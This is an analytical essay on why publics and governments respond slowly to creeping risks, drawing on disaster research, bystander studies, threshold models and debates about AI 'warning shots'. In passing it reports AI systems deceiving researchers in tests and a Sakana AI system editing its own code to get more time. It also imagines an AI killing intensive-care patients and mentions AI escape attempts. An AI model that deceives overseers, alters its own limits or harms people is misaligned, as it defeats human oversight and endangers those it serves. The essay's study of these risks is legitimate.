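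Success against a symptom can make the underlying problem worse. Suppose a hospital contains an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Newspapers stop covering it, but doctors elsewhere go on overprescribing antibiotics, which allows resistance to spread. Boin and colleagues argue that attention may fade in this way while the underlying threat continues to grow.

They also give two reasons for inaction that have nothing to do with perception and that better graphs would do little to address. A politician who declares a crisis may have to explain why nobody acted earlier. A society may also recognise the danger but decide to live with it because many people depend on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics or petrol cars.

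The concept of a creeping crisis helps describe neglect, but it isn't evidence that slow threats are usually neglected. An inadequate response is part of the definition, so a slow threat that a government dealt with early and well would not count as a creeping crisis. Boin and colleagues offer the concept as a starting point for research and list successful management of creeping crises among the questions still to be studied.

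### The Lemoine effect

In *The Lemoine Effect*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply a similar idea to alarms about AI. They argue that the most easily alarmed person will always raise an alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the alarm but learn not to take the concern seriously, so it is hard to raise again when the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable.

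Yudkowsky and Soares named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They think he was probably wrong. They point out that in science fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings had long been a bright red line, and the heroes always took it seriously. But the first real machines to make the claim were programs trained to imitate human writing, so there was good reason to doubt them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the world crosses "a dull reddish-brown line" before it reaches the red one, and that companies and governments get used to ignoring the line as its colour slowly brightens.

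Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in more dangerous behaviour. For example, AI systems have deceived researchers in tests, and one system built by Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. They acknowledge that these were small incidents involving weak systems, and that nobody knows whether the models were really scheming or only acting out a familiar role. But they fear that people will keep making the same excuses when the systems are no longer weak.

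Liu and colleagues' advice to set a clear threshold would be hard to apply to a question such as "Has an AI ever tried to escape?" If the first case is a clumsy attempt by a harmless program, the answer becomes yes when little has happened, and later, more serious attempts do not change it. A threshold that specified how capable the system had to be, or how far the attempt had to get, would avoid this problem but would be harder to explain.

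The claim that someone always raises the alarm too early is almost bound to be true, since there are many commentators and some worry about everything. But the argument depends on early dismissals making people less responsive to later alarms, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not measure whether they do. Their examples also go no further than 2025. People may have ignored those incidents because they were minor, in which case a serious one would still get attention. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this could happen, though they would not count on it.

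### Habituation or learning

Gradual change also gives people more chances to notice a danger and more time to respond. Bostrom's hope that a slow takeoff would let institutions react depends on this. Boin and colleagues call the time that a creeping crisis allows "a precious commodity". Vaughan makes a similar point about the years before the shuttle accidents, although NASA did not use that time.

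Weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and then sees a series of independent incidents, each 1.2 times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. One incident raises the probability only to about 12%. Ten raise it to about 41%, and twenty to about 81%. But the person will reach these figures only by keeping a running total. Someone who compares each incident with the previous one, finds it much the same and forgets about it will still put the chance at about 10% after the twentieth.

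Polling suggests that people do learn something from gradual warming. Bergquist and Warshaw estimated concern about climate change in each US state over many years. Concern rose and fell with temperature nationally and responded modestly to temperatures within states. They expect further warming to increase concern, but not to produce a consensus by itself. The national pattern is weak evidence on its own because news coverage and politics were changing at the same time, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop responding.

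Comparing places that have changed by the same amount at different times would help separate learning from habituation. Suppose one town warmed by 1 °C over the past five years, while another warmed by 1 °C twenty years ago and has stayed there since. The two towns should be about equally concerned if people learn from the total change, but the recently warmed town should be more concerned if people get used to it. Moore and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind between US counties and found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual temperatures were by recent standards, even after allowing for total warming since the 1980s. This favours habituation, but they describe it as an initial result that needs more work.

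An experiment could test the Lemoine effect more directly. Researchers could show one randomly chosen group a series of AI incidents that grow from trivial to serious over several months, and show another group only the last incident. If the first group was less alarmed by the last incident, the result would give Yudkowsky and Soares some support. If it was more alarmed, the earlier incidents would have served as evidence of danger. The researchers should also ask both groups which rules they would support, because people can be bored by a danger and still want the government to act on it.

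## How private worry becomes public action

People who have recognised a danger and have not become used to it may still do nothing if nobody else seems worried, as with the dog walkers at the leaking dam. Whether people act on a danger therefore depends partly on how worried others appear to be.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three students sat together without actors, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38%), even after it had filled the room, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

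That is far fewer than the results for students who sat alone would suggest. If each of the three people in a group independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

The usual explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people in a group privately share a feeling or opinion but wrongly believe that the others do not. A student who is unsure about the smoke tries to look calm while checking how the other two are reacting. The others do the same, so each worried student sees two people who look calm.

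The students who had stayed put gave a different account, saying they had decided the smoke did not come from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them fill in the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Grace, who quotes these answers, doesn't think they rule out a wish to avoid looking scared, because someone with that wish might well settle on a harmless explanation. If she is right, such people could sincerely tell a pollster they weren't worried about a danger that would have alarmed them had they faced it alone.

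Embarrassment can't explain everything, though. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, people heard someone who seemed to be having a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they thought that four others could hear it too, even though the others could not see how they reacted. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open-science textbook, describes another possible cause, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person does less because they assume that someone else will step in. When a danger threatens a whole country, a citizen can easily assume that the government has experts working on it.

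Groups do better in some real emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was most likely when the most people were around. This may be partly because a larger crowd contains more people who might help, but the groups in the smoke experiment had the same advantage and did worse. A more important difference may be that a fight is hard to mistake for something harmless. The smoke experiment is probably a better guide to ambiguous dangers than to obvious ones, and the early signs of a catastrophe are often ambiguous.

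### The person who goes second

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a few people willing to act early. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. It reflects what the person could lose by acting as well as how strongly they feel. For example, a teacher without a permanent post may be as angry as her colleagues but wait for more of them to strike before she joins, because she has more to lose.

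Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

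He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to go second, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. Here *r*(*t*) is the proportion of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. If 20% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 20% or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

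Sudden jumps also occur with more realistic thresholds. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve, keeping the average at 25 while varying the standard deviation (a measure of spread). As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

Luck also affects whether a riot spreads. If a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, with 1% of people at each, a random crowd of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nobody who will start. It has a further 14% chance of containing one person who will start but nobody who will join a lone rioter. Just over half of the crowds drawn from this city would therefore produce at most one rioter.

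Personal ties can also change the result. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 out of 100 people have joined, and an onlooker has a threshold of 50%. She would normally stay out, but she gives her friends twice as much weight as strangers, and 15 of her 20 friends have joined. With this weighting, participation is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins.

The model gives a reason to be careful about judging people's concern by their actions. The lack of a mass movement about AI, for example, could mean that many people are waiting for others to start. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe an extreme case in which everyone in a group would join as soon as one other person did, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens.

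In Granovetter's model, people always act at exactly their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko let them sometimes act before reaching it or hold back after. In their simulations, a little of this randomness made the outcome depend less on the exact make-up of the group, because someone might go second by chance. It could also start a movement in a group with too few willing leaders. These effects were much stronger in larger groups, so one missing person should matter less in a country than in a crowd in a public square.

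Granovetter did not test this theory on real crowds, and thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Cascade models became a popular way to explain the Arab Spring uprisings, as Slee (2012) notes in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, an essay on the models' problems. But these models can explain either a revolution or the absence of one by assuming different thresholds, which nobody has observed, so they are hard to prove wrong. The model is more useful for showing that similar publics could behave very differently than for predicting what any real public will do.

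### When a crowd is the evidence

Thresholds are especially hard to observe when people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this *preference falsification*. He argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. The government can then seem secure until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger and the government's support collapses.

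The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised even the people who took part. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that by hiding their opposition, East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Lenin had made the same mistake. Kuran recalled in an interview with the magazine Persuasion that only weeks before the Russian Revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never live to see the great revolution.

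The Monday evening protests in Leipzig, East Germany, show how hidden opposition can become visible. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann analysed them in a 1994 paper as an information cascade, in which people learned from the turnout. A resident who saw a large crowd learned that many others were unhappy enough to risk arrest. If the next crowd was larger, the resident learned that the first protest had not frightened people off. People could become more willing to join from one Monday to the next even if nothing about the government had changed.

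People in a democracy who worry about a catastrophe usually risk ridicule rather than prison, so they have less reason to hide their views than East Germans did. This makes hidden concern less likely to surface suddenly, though some people still have a lot to lose by speaking. For example, an engineer who thinks her employer's product is dangerous may keep quiet until several colleagues have spoken.

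### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He was answering people who thought it was too early to work on making such AI safe and who expected to know when the time came. His argument has four main premises:

1. When people hesitate to act on signs of danger, they are often afraid of looking foolish, although they think they are unsure about the danger.
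2. A fire alarm frees them to act because it creates common knowledge that acting is acceptable.
3. No development in AI will do this before artificial general intelligence exists, because people will be able to dispute every earlier sign.
4. By then it will probably be too late to do much.

People who wait for an unmistakable sign will probably wait too long, so they should decide what to do based on the evidence they already have.

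Yudkowsky supports the first premise with a test. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within a certain number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, should imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do. If acting then seems much easier, doubt about the date was not what held the person back. The test is useful for examining one's own hesitation, but it can't show how common the fear of looking foolish is.

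Yudkowsky begins his case for the third premise with two historical examples. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they built a working aeroplane. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that if people at the front of a field can be so wrong about their own work, outsiders have little hope of recognising the last few years before a breakthrough. The examples are striking, but he picked them because the experts were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often experts make such mistakes.

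Achievements in AI are also easy to explain away. People once thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that a machine could play excellent chess without it. Yudkowsky expected people to argue after each new success that it hadn't required general intelligence either. He also noted that leading researchers said they would believe artificial general intelligence was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, which would leave almost no time to prepare.

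Events since 2017 fit this prediction fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation), art and driving as tests that people had proposed as signs that artificial general intelligence was close. AI has since met these tests, but most people did not conclude that artificial general intelligence was close. The same could be expected if the tests were poor indicators, so this doesn't show that people were ignoring a real alarm.

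Yudkowsky doubted that a clearer sign would help much. He proposed a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that has ignored a danger in many obvious ways will not suddenly become competent after the next warning. This is better read as a warning against wishful thinking than as a law. It is also in some tension with the fire-alarm argument, which suggests that people might act sensibly if they knew others would join them.

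### Grace's objections

In her reply, Grace agrees that people are often less cautious when others are watching. But she disputes that they need a fire alarm to overcome this, and points out that real alarms often aren't enough. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, the person sitting alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions and responded quickly when a person in a safety vest told them to leave.

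Grace suspects that alarms mostly work in other ways, such as by waking people, making an unbearable noise and, in a school or student residence, showing that someone in authority expects everybody to leave. A student can then grumble that there is no fire and walk out without seeming afraid. A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* adds that people have practised responding to alarms since childhood. If training and authority matter this much, a government could prepare for an AI emergency by deciding in advance who will give the order to act and rehearsing the response.

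Grace also questions how much people can learn about society from the smoke experiment. The students were never in danger, and the groups may not have been the ones making a mistake. Seeing two companions stay calm is some evidence that smoke is harmless, and people on their own may be too jumpy. The experiment also lasted only minutes, whereas people can discuss a danger such as AI for years. In her experience, somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person sniffs the air, and concern builds if the answers are worrying.

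Grace thinks societies usually come to act through this kind of gradual escalation. She gives the example of research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genetic material from different sources. A few people worried about some experiments, and concern grew until scientists held a conference on the risks at Asilomar in California, although some colleagues opposed them throughout. No single event made the danger undeniable to everyone at once. Grace admits that she knows only some of the history of her examples, but one such case is enough to show that public action does not always require an alarm.

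People may hesitate to act early on a risk because they don't want to stand out, rather than because they don't want to show fear. Grace notices that people also find it hard to be the first to dance at a party or to correct a professor's equation. Acting may become easier once a few people have spoken up, because others can then join them and enjoy their approval. But the issue may also become identified with one political side, which makes it harder for the other side to join.

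Threshold models help explain when each writer would be right. Granovetter's first crowd needs no alarm or common knowledge, because each person only has to see enough others act. This is close to Grace's gradual escalation. In the second crowd, the process stops almost at once, and something from outside has to restart it. A society could resemble either crowd, and an observer could not tell which from its average level of concern.

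The two writers also agree more about AI than their disagreement about alarms suggests. Grace says in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that society will coordinate too late. Her objections are strong against the claim that people stay paralysed without an alarm, but weaker against the claim that they will act too slowly, because gradual escalation takes time and nobody knows how much time is available.

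### Knowing what others have seen

Visible evidence can shorten this process because people can see that others have seen it too. If an engineer writes privately to every household below the dam to say that it is cracking, each family knows about the danger but not whether the neighbours have opened their letters or believed them. If part of the dam slumps during the summer fair instead, everyone sees it and sees the others looking, so a family can pack the car that evening without having to explain why.

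This works only if the event is hard to misread. People can see the same incident and disagree about what it means, as they have with AI systems that misbehave in laboratories. Each person then knows that the others have seen it but doesn't know whether they are worried.

A published poll can directly correct pluralistic ignorance by showing people how many others are worried, provided that they hear about the poll and expect others to have heard about it too. When a newspaper reports that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, a reader who thought she was in a small minority learns that she is not. But answering a pollster takes a few minutes and carries no risk, so it reveals much less about what people are prepared to do than turning up in Leipzig did.

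Open letters show the opinions of fewer people, but the signatories put their names to them. Grace suggests that news of the physicist Stephen Hawking's concern about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's win over a leading human Go player was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for judging the danger. She also recommends surveys of experts as evidence that worried people can cite. A civil servant who cites a survey is less exposed than one who mentions only a bad feeling. In one survey that Grace helped run, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at about 5%.

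Whether this leads to action depends on what people are waiting for. In Granovetter's second crowd, a letter that persuaded one more person to act would bring in all the others. A poll showing that most of the crowd was angry would change nothing if people responded only to what others did. A conditional pledge would work better for them, such as a promise by researchers to stop a certain kind of work if 500 colleagues promise the same. Each signature would reveal a person's willingness to act, and nobody would have to act first.

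## Why some disasters change policy and others do not

For public alarm to change a law, officials have to take up the problem, agree on a measure and pass it, while other problems compete for their time. Some disasters push a government through all these steps within months or a few years, while others lead to little more than speeches, or to a forceful response to the wrong problem.

### From an event to a law

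Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event a *focusing event* if it draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea, studied oil spills among other disasters. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of oil. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for such spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the accident.

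John Kingdon's idea of a *policy window* helps explain the timing. A window is a short period in which a measure can pass because people see a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. These conditions usually develop separately. Before the Alaskan spill, Congress had proposals but was under too little pressure to agree on one, and the spill added that pressure. If nobody has a proposal ready when a focusing event occurs, the window may close before anyone writes one.

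Windows close because people lose interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called the usual pattern the *issue-attention cycle* and divided it into five stages. With smog, one of his examples, the air is already bad in the pre-problem stage and some experts are alarmed, but most people pay no attention. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, the public notices the problem, often after a dramatic event, and is very confident that the government can solve it quickly. In the third stage, people learn what they would have to give up for a solution. Cleaner air might require less driving, for example, which would be unwelcome to the millions of people who like their cars. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, often while news coverage is shifting to a newer problem. In the post-problem stage, the issue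 gets only occasional attention.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffered from it, its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was not exciting to watch. Many catastrophic risks fit this description between disasters. Before a pandemic begins, hardly anyone is suffering from the disease, and a laboratory with poor safety procedures looks much like any other.

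Downs relied on his own impressions, so *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for his pattern in government records. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the time of greatest public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak decade, it averaged 66% higher afterwards.

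That figure is rough, because the only earlier years in the data for defence and international affairs were 1933 to 1939, and because a reorganised department may carry on much as before. But the result fits Downs's observation that new agencies usually outlive the interest that created them. A brief alarm can have lasting effects if the government sets up an agency or programme before the alarm passes. Peters and Hogwood add that if people discover the cost only after a law has passed, the programme already has staff and beneficiaries who will defend it.

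### What voters reward

A politician who wants to use a policy window also has to think about the next election. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters reward presidents for helping after a disaster but not for preparing for one.

One study compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in 3,141 counties. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness included flood protection and planning for earthquakes. The study controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. A doubling of relief spending was associated with a gain of about 0.3 percentage points in the vote share of the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

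Yet preparedness was good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. It would also prevent damage in later cycles, but flood defences wear out, and future savings are worth less than present ones. They assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, which makes each cycle's benefit worth about a third less than the previous one's. With the first cycle's benefit also reduced by a third, the total is roughly $7.37 × (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …), or about $15.

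The estimate's standard error implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27, even if the assumptions about wear and interest are right. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. But even the bottom of the range would justify spending more on preparedness.

Between 1985 and 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Spending on preparedness fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because critics of the response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on poor help for victims. The government mainly learned from these disasters to provide more relief.

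Healy and Malhotra draw several possible explanations from earlier research but don't test them separately. A household can see a relief payment but not the flood that a new embankment prevented. It also keeps the whole payment, whereas it shares the embankment with its neighbours. And the president who funded the embankment may have left office by the time it proves useful.

The same incentives would be more harmful for a catastrophe from which society could not recover. Only preparation would help, and there would be no relief effort for voters to reward. Officials can still prepare for other reasons, including professional duty, and preparing for a danger that became a major election issue might win votes in a way that local flood protection does not.

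### Eighty-five countries

If governments learn mainly to provide relief, a bad run of disasters need not lead to better protection. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 85 countries. Under the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations agreement, governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, in areas such as early warning and education. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the hazards it had faced in the earlier period. They measured those hazards by events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, relative to the country's long-term average.

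Countries that had suffered more than usual from disasters did not improve more than the others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. This held after allowing for income, starting scores and types of hazard. Reform was still common, with 74% of the countries reporting some improvement.

Individual countries differed greatly. In 2011 Japan suffered an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear accident at Fukushima, yet its average score did not change. Chile, whose economic losses were also far above its long-term average, reported an improvement of 0.85 points, the second largest in the study.

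The scores are imperfect evidence because governments rated themselves, and national figures can miss what towns and households do. Japan may also have had little room to improve, although starting scores made no difference across the whole sample. The study also measured disasters against each country's own past, so some that counted as large may not have drawn much national attention. In Australia, for example, floods and storms that killed 21 people put the death toll at nearly three times its normal level. The study is therefore strong evidence that disasters do not automatically bring reform, but weaker evidence about the rare disasters that dominate the news for months.

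Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that whether a disaster changes policy depends on what happens after people start paying attention. Organised groups compete to explain the event, and a divided political system can make it harder for any of them to win. Leaders may promise reform, but may also insist that the existing system works. Where disasters are frequent, rebuilding can use up the money and time needed for prevention, though the study did not establish that this was why policy did not change.

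### Eight conditions for a warning shot

The sceptical 2026 post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for an event to bring about effective action against superintelligence. The post favours an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, so effective action here means restraints on development, and better defences against misuse would not be enough. It discusses several possible events, including a pandemic that someone starts with help from AI and a cyberattack on infrastructure such as power or water. The verdicts in the table summarise that discussion.

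| Condition | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible | Plausible |
| Timely | Prevention is still possible afterwards | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | The shock comes within a short time | Yes | Doubtful |
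| Unexpected | People are surprised enough to reconsider | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played a real part | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Ready response | A workable policy has well-placed advocates | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would frighten people, but they might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, which has complicated policy on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous). Even if investigators proved that someone had engineered the pathogen behind a new pandemic, they would still have to find out whether AI had made a difference. An AI company might find the culprit's requests in its records. But it may not have kept them, and the culprit could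 have split the work among several accounts or used a model that nobody was monitoring. Meanwhile, doctors would be using AI to fight the disease, so the public might conclude that the world needed more AI.

How much an attack on infrastructure disrupts daily life seems to matter more than how technically skilled it is. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's electricity supply in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it.

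Investigators may find it easier to establish AI's role in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. After hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly the code had changed suggested that they had used AI, and OpenAI traced a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face to its own agents. But people may get used to such incidents before a seriously damaging one occurs. An attack also disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and the post describes it as the kind of event that will become more common. AI companies can also argue that defenders need better AI. If the attacker were a hostile state, the public would probably direct most of its anger at that state.

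The chance of a successful warning shot depends heavily on how many of these eight conditions an event must meet. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, an event would meet all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If only four were necessary, it would meet those four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Both figures would be higher if the calculation accounted for conditions that tend to occur together. For example, a sudden event is more likely to be visceral.

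Several of the conditions do not seem necessary. "Likely" describes the chance that an event will happen, which does not affect how people respond once it has. In Grace's example of recombinant DNA, scientists organised a conference on the risks without waiting for anything visceral or sudden. An event also does not have to be very unexpected. Members of Congress had discussed oil spills for years before the Exxon Valdez accident, so they must have thought one possible. The accident probably had its effect mainly by making the problem harder to postpone, rather than by changing their estimate of the risk.

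Whether public backlash is necessary depends on the policy. A ban on more capable AI would probably need strong public hostility, while a requirement to test systems before release might not. The event must always come early enough to act on, and people must connect it with the right danger. Having a plan ready beforehand is close to necessary when time is short, but with several years to spare, a government could commission one after the event.

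The paper bases its list of conditions on reasoning and does not test it against a broad sample of past disasters. Researchers could test it by scoring many disasters on all eight conditions before checking which disasters led to reform. The paper also leaves open whether several smaller events and imperfect policies could add up to effective control, in which case no single event would have to meet every condition.

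### Responses to the wrong problem

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were sudden, horrifying and unexpected, and the US government soon knew that al-Qaeda was responsible. The United States attacked the group's bases in Afghanistan within a month. In March 2003 it also invaded Iraq, although the official commission on the attacks later reported that it had seen no evidence that Iraq helped al-Qaeda carry them out.

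Some American politicians and officials had wanted to remove Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, since the 1990s. The September 11 attacks made the public and Congress much more willing to accept a war. Having a response ready can therefore be dangerous as well as useful. When a policy window opens, the proposal with the best-placed advocates may get through even if it has little to do with what happened.

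The attacks also seem to have shifted money from other dangers to terrorism. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for hurricanes, floods and earthquakes fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. This fall came shortly before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. If grants to firefighters, which were mostly related to terrorism, count as preparedness, spending rose to $3.55.

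A mistaken explanation can also gain believers as people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an *availability cascade* in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). One person expresses a belief about a danger, and others repeat it, partly because they take the first person's word as evidence and partly to protect their reputations. The more often people hear the belief, the more plausible it seems. This can happen with both true and false beliefs, so the first explanation to spread after a disaster may have an advantage even if it is wrong.

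Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, imagines how this could happen with AI. A system that controls intensive-care equipment decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. The scenario illustrates how an event that seems unmistakable when described in advance may be confusing as it happens. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups who get their news from different sources may not agree on the basic facts.

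Even people who correctly blame AI for a disaster may disagree about what to do. The If Anyone Builds It website describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies could then say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build a better system to defend against pandemics. That might be a reasonable response to the threat of another attack, but it would not address the danger of companies losing control of their own systems, and it could make that loss of control happen sooner.

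### Organising before the event

Elmore concludes that people who want controls on AI should not count on a disaster to persuade the public. In her view, a warning shot works when people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She gives as an example her own reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. She had followed debates about whether a machine could ever use language like a human, so when she saw one do it, she decided that AI more capable than people would arrive in her lifetime. Within months she left her job and founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI.

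Elmore's own case shows how preparation can work, but most people who used ChatGPT did not become campaigners. She also leads an organisation that does the kind of work she considers decisive, so independent examples are more useful.

Activists in Europe had been campaigning against genetic engineering since the 1980s. In the late 1990s, shipments of genetically modified soya from the United States gave them something concrete to oppose, at a time when mad cow disease had badly damaged trust in food regulators. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004, although nobody had shown that one had made anyone ill. The campaigners could use the shipments and the distrust of regulators partly because they already had organisations and arguments in place.

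Genetically modified crops caused much less controversy in the United States than in Europe, as Nisbet (2006) noted in a study of 25 years of newspaper coverage. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of organised groups, because mad cow disease had hit Europe much harder and American farmers had more to lose from a ban. Major scientific bodies have found no greater risk in eating approved modified crops than in eating ordinary ones. Organised groups can win strict rules without a disaster, whether or not they are right about the danger.

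Another way to prepare is to agree in advance on what would count as a reason to act. In a comment below Elmore's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen complains that people who say they are waiting for a warning shot seldom say what would count as one. In practice, he says, they mean that they will believe in the risk when an event convinces them of it. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests describing a demonstration to politicians, military officers or other influential people beforehand and getting them to agree that something must be done if it succeeds.

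Elmore is wary of relying on specific predictions, because AI could cause harm in many ways and the actual event may not be the one people were told to expect. She would rather teach a general view, for example that developers should pause when they don't understand what their systems are doing. This would apply to more events but leave more room to argue about whether a particular event was serious enough. A written agreement could limit such arguments by naming several kinds of event and stating who must respond to each and how soon.

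## When waiting for evidence is reasonable

Delay is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the council with the leaking dam could either drain the reservoir at once, which would leave local farms without water for the summer, or spend two weeks drilling test holes first. If the wet patch comes from a broken pipe, drilling first would save the harvest. But if water is eroding the dam, the town may lose its only chance to prevent a flood during those two weeks. The council has to choose before it knows the cause, so it is fairer to judge the decision by what the council could reasonably have expected than by how things turned out.

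### The case for waiting

Early measures use money and effort that could go towards dangers people already know to be real. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want stronger evidence before governments restrict AI. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

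Early measures may also target the wrong danger, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). If the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, it makes sense to let only a few companies build powerful AI, because governments can watch them closely. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends. The same policy could then concentrate power and leave thousands of products relying on one model, so that a single flaw would expose them all. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

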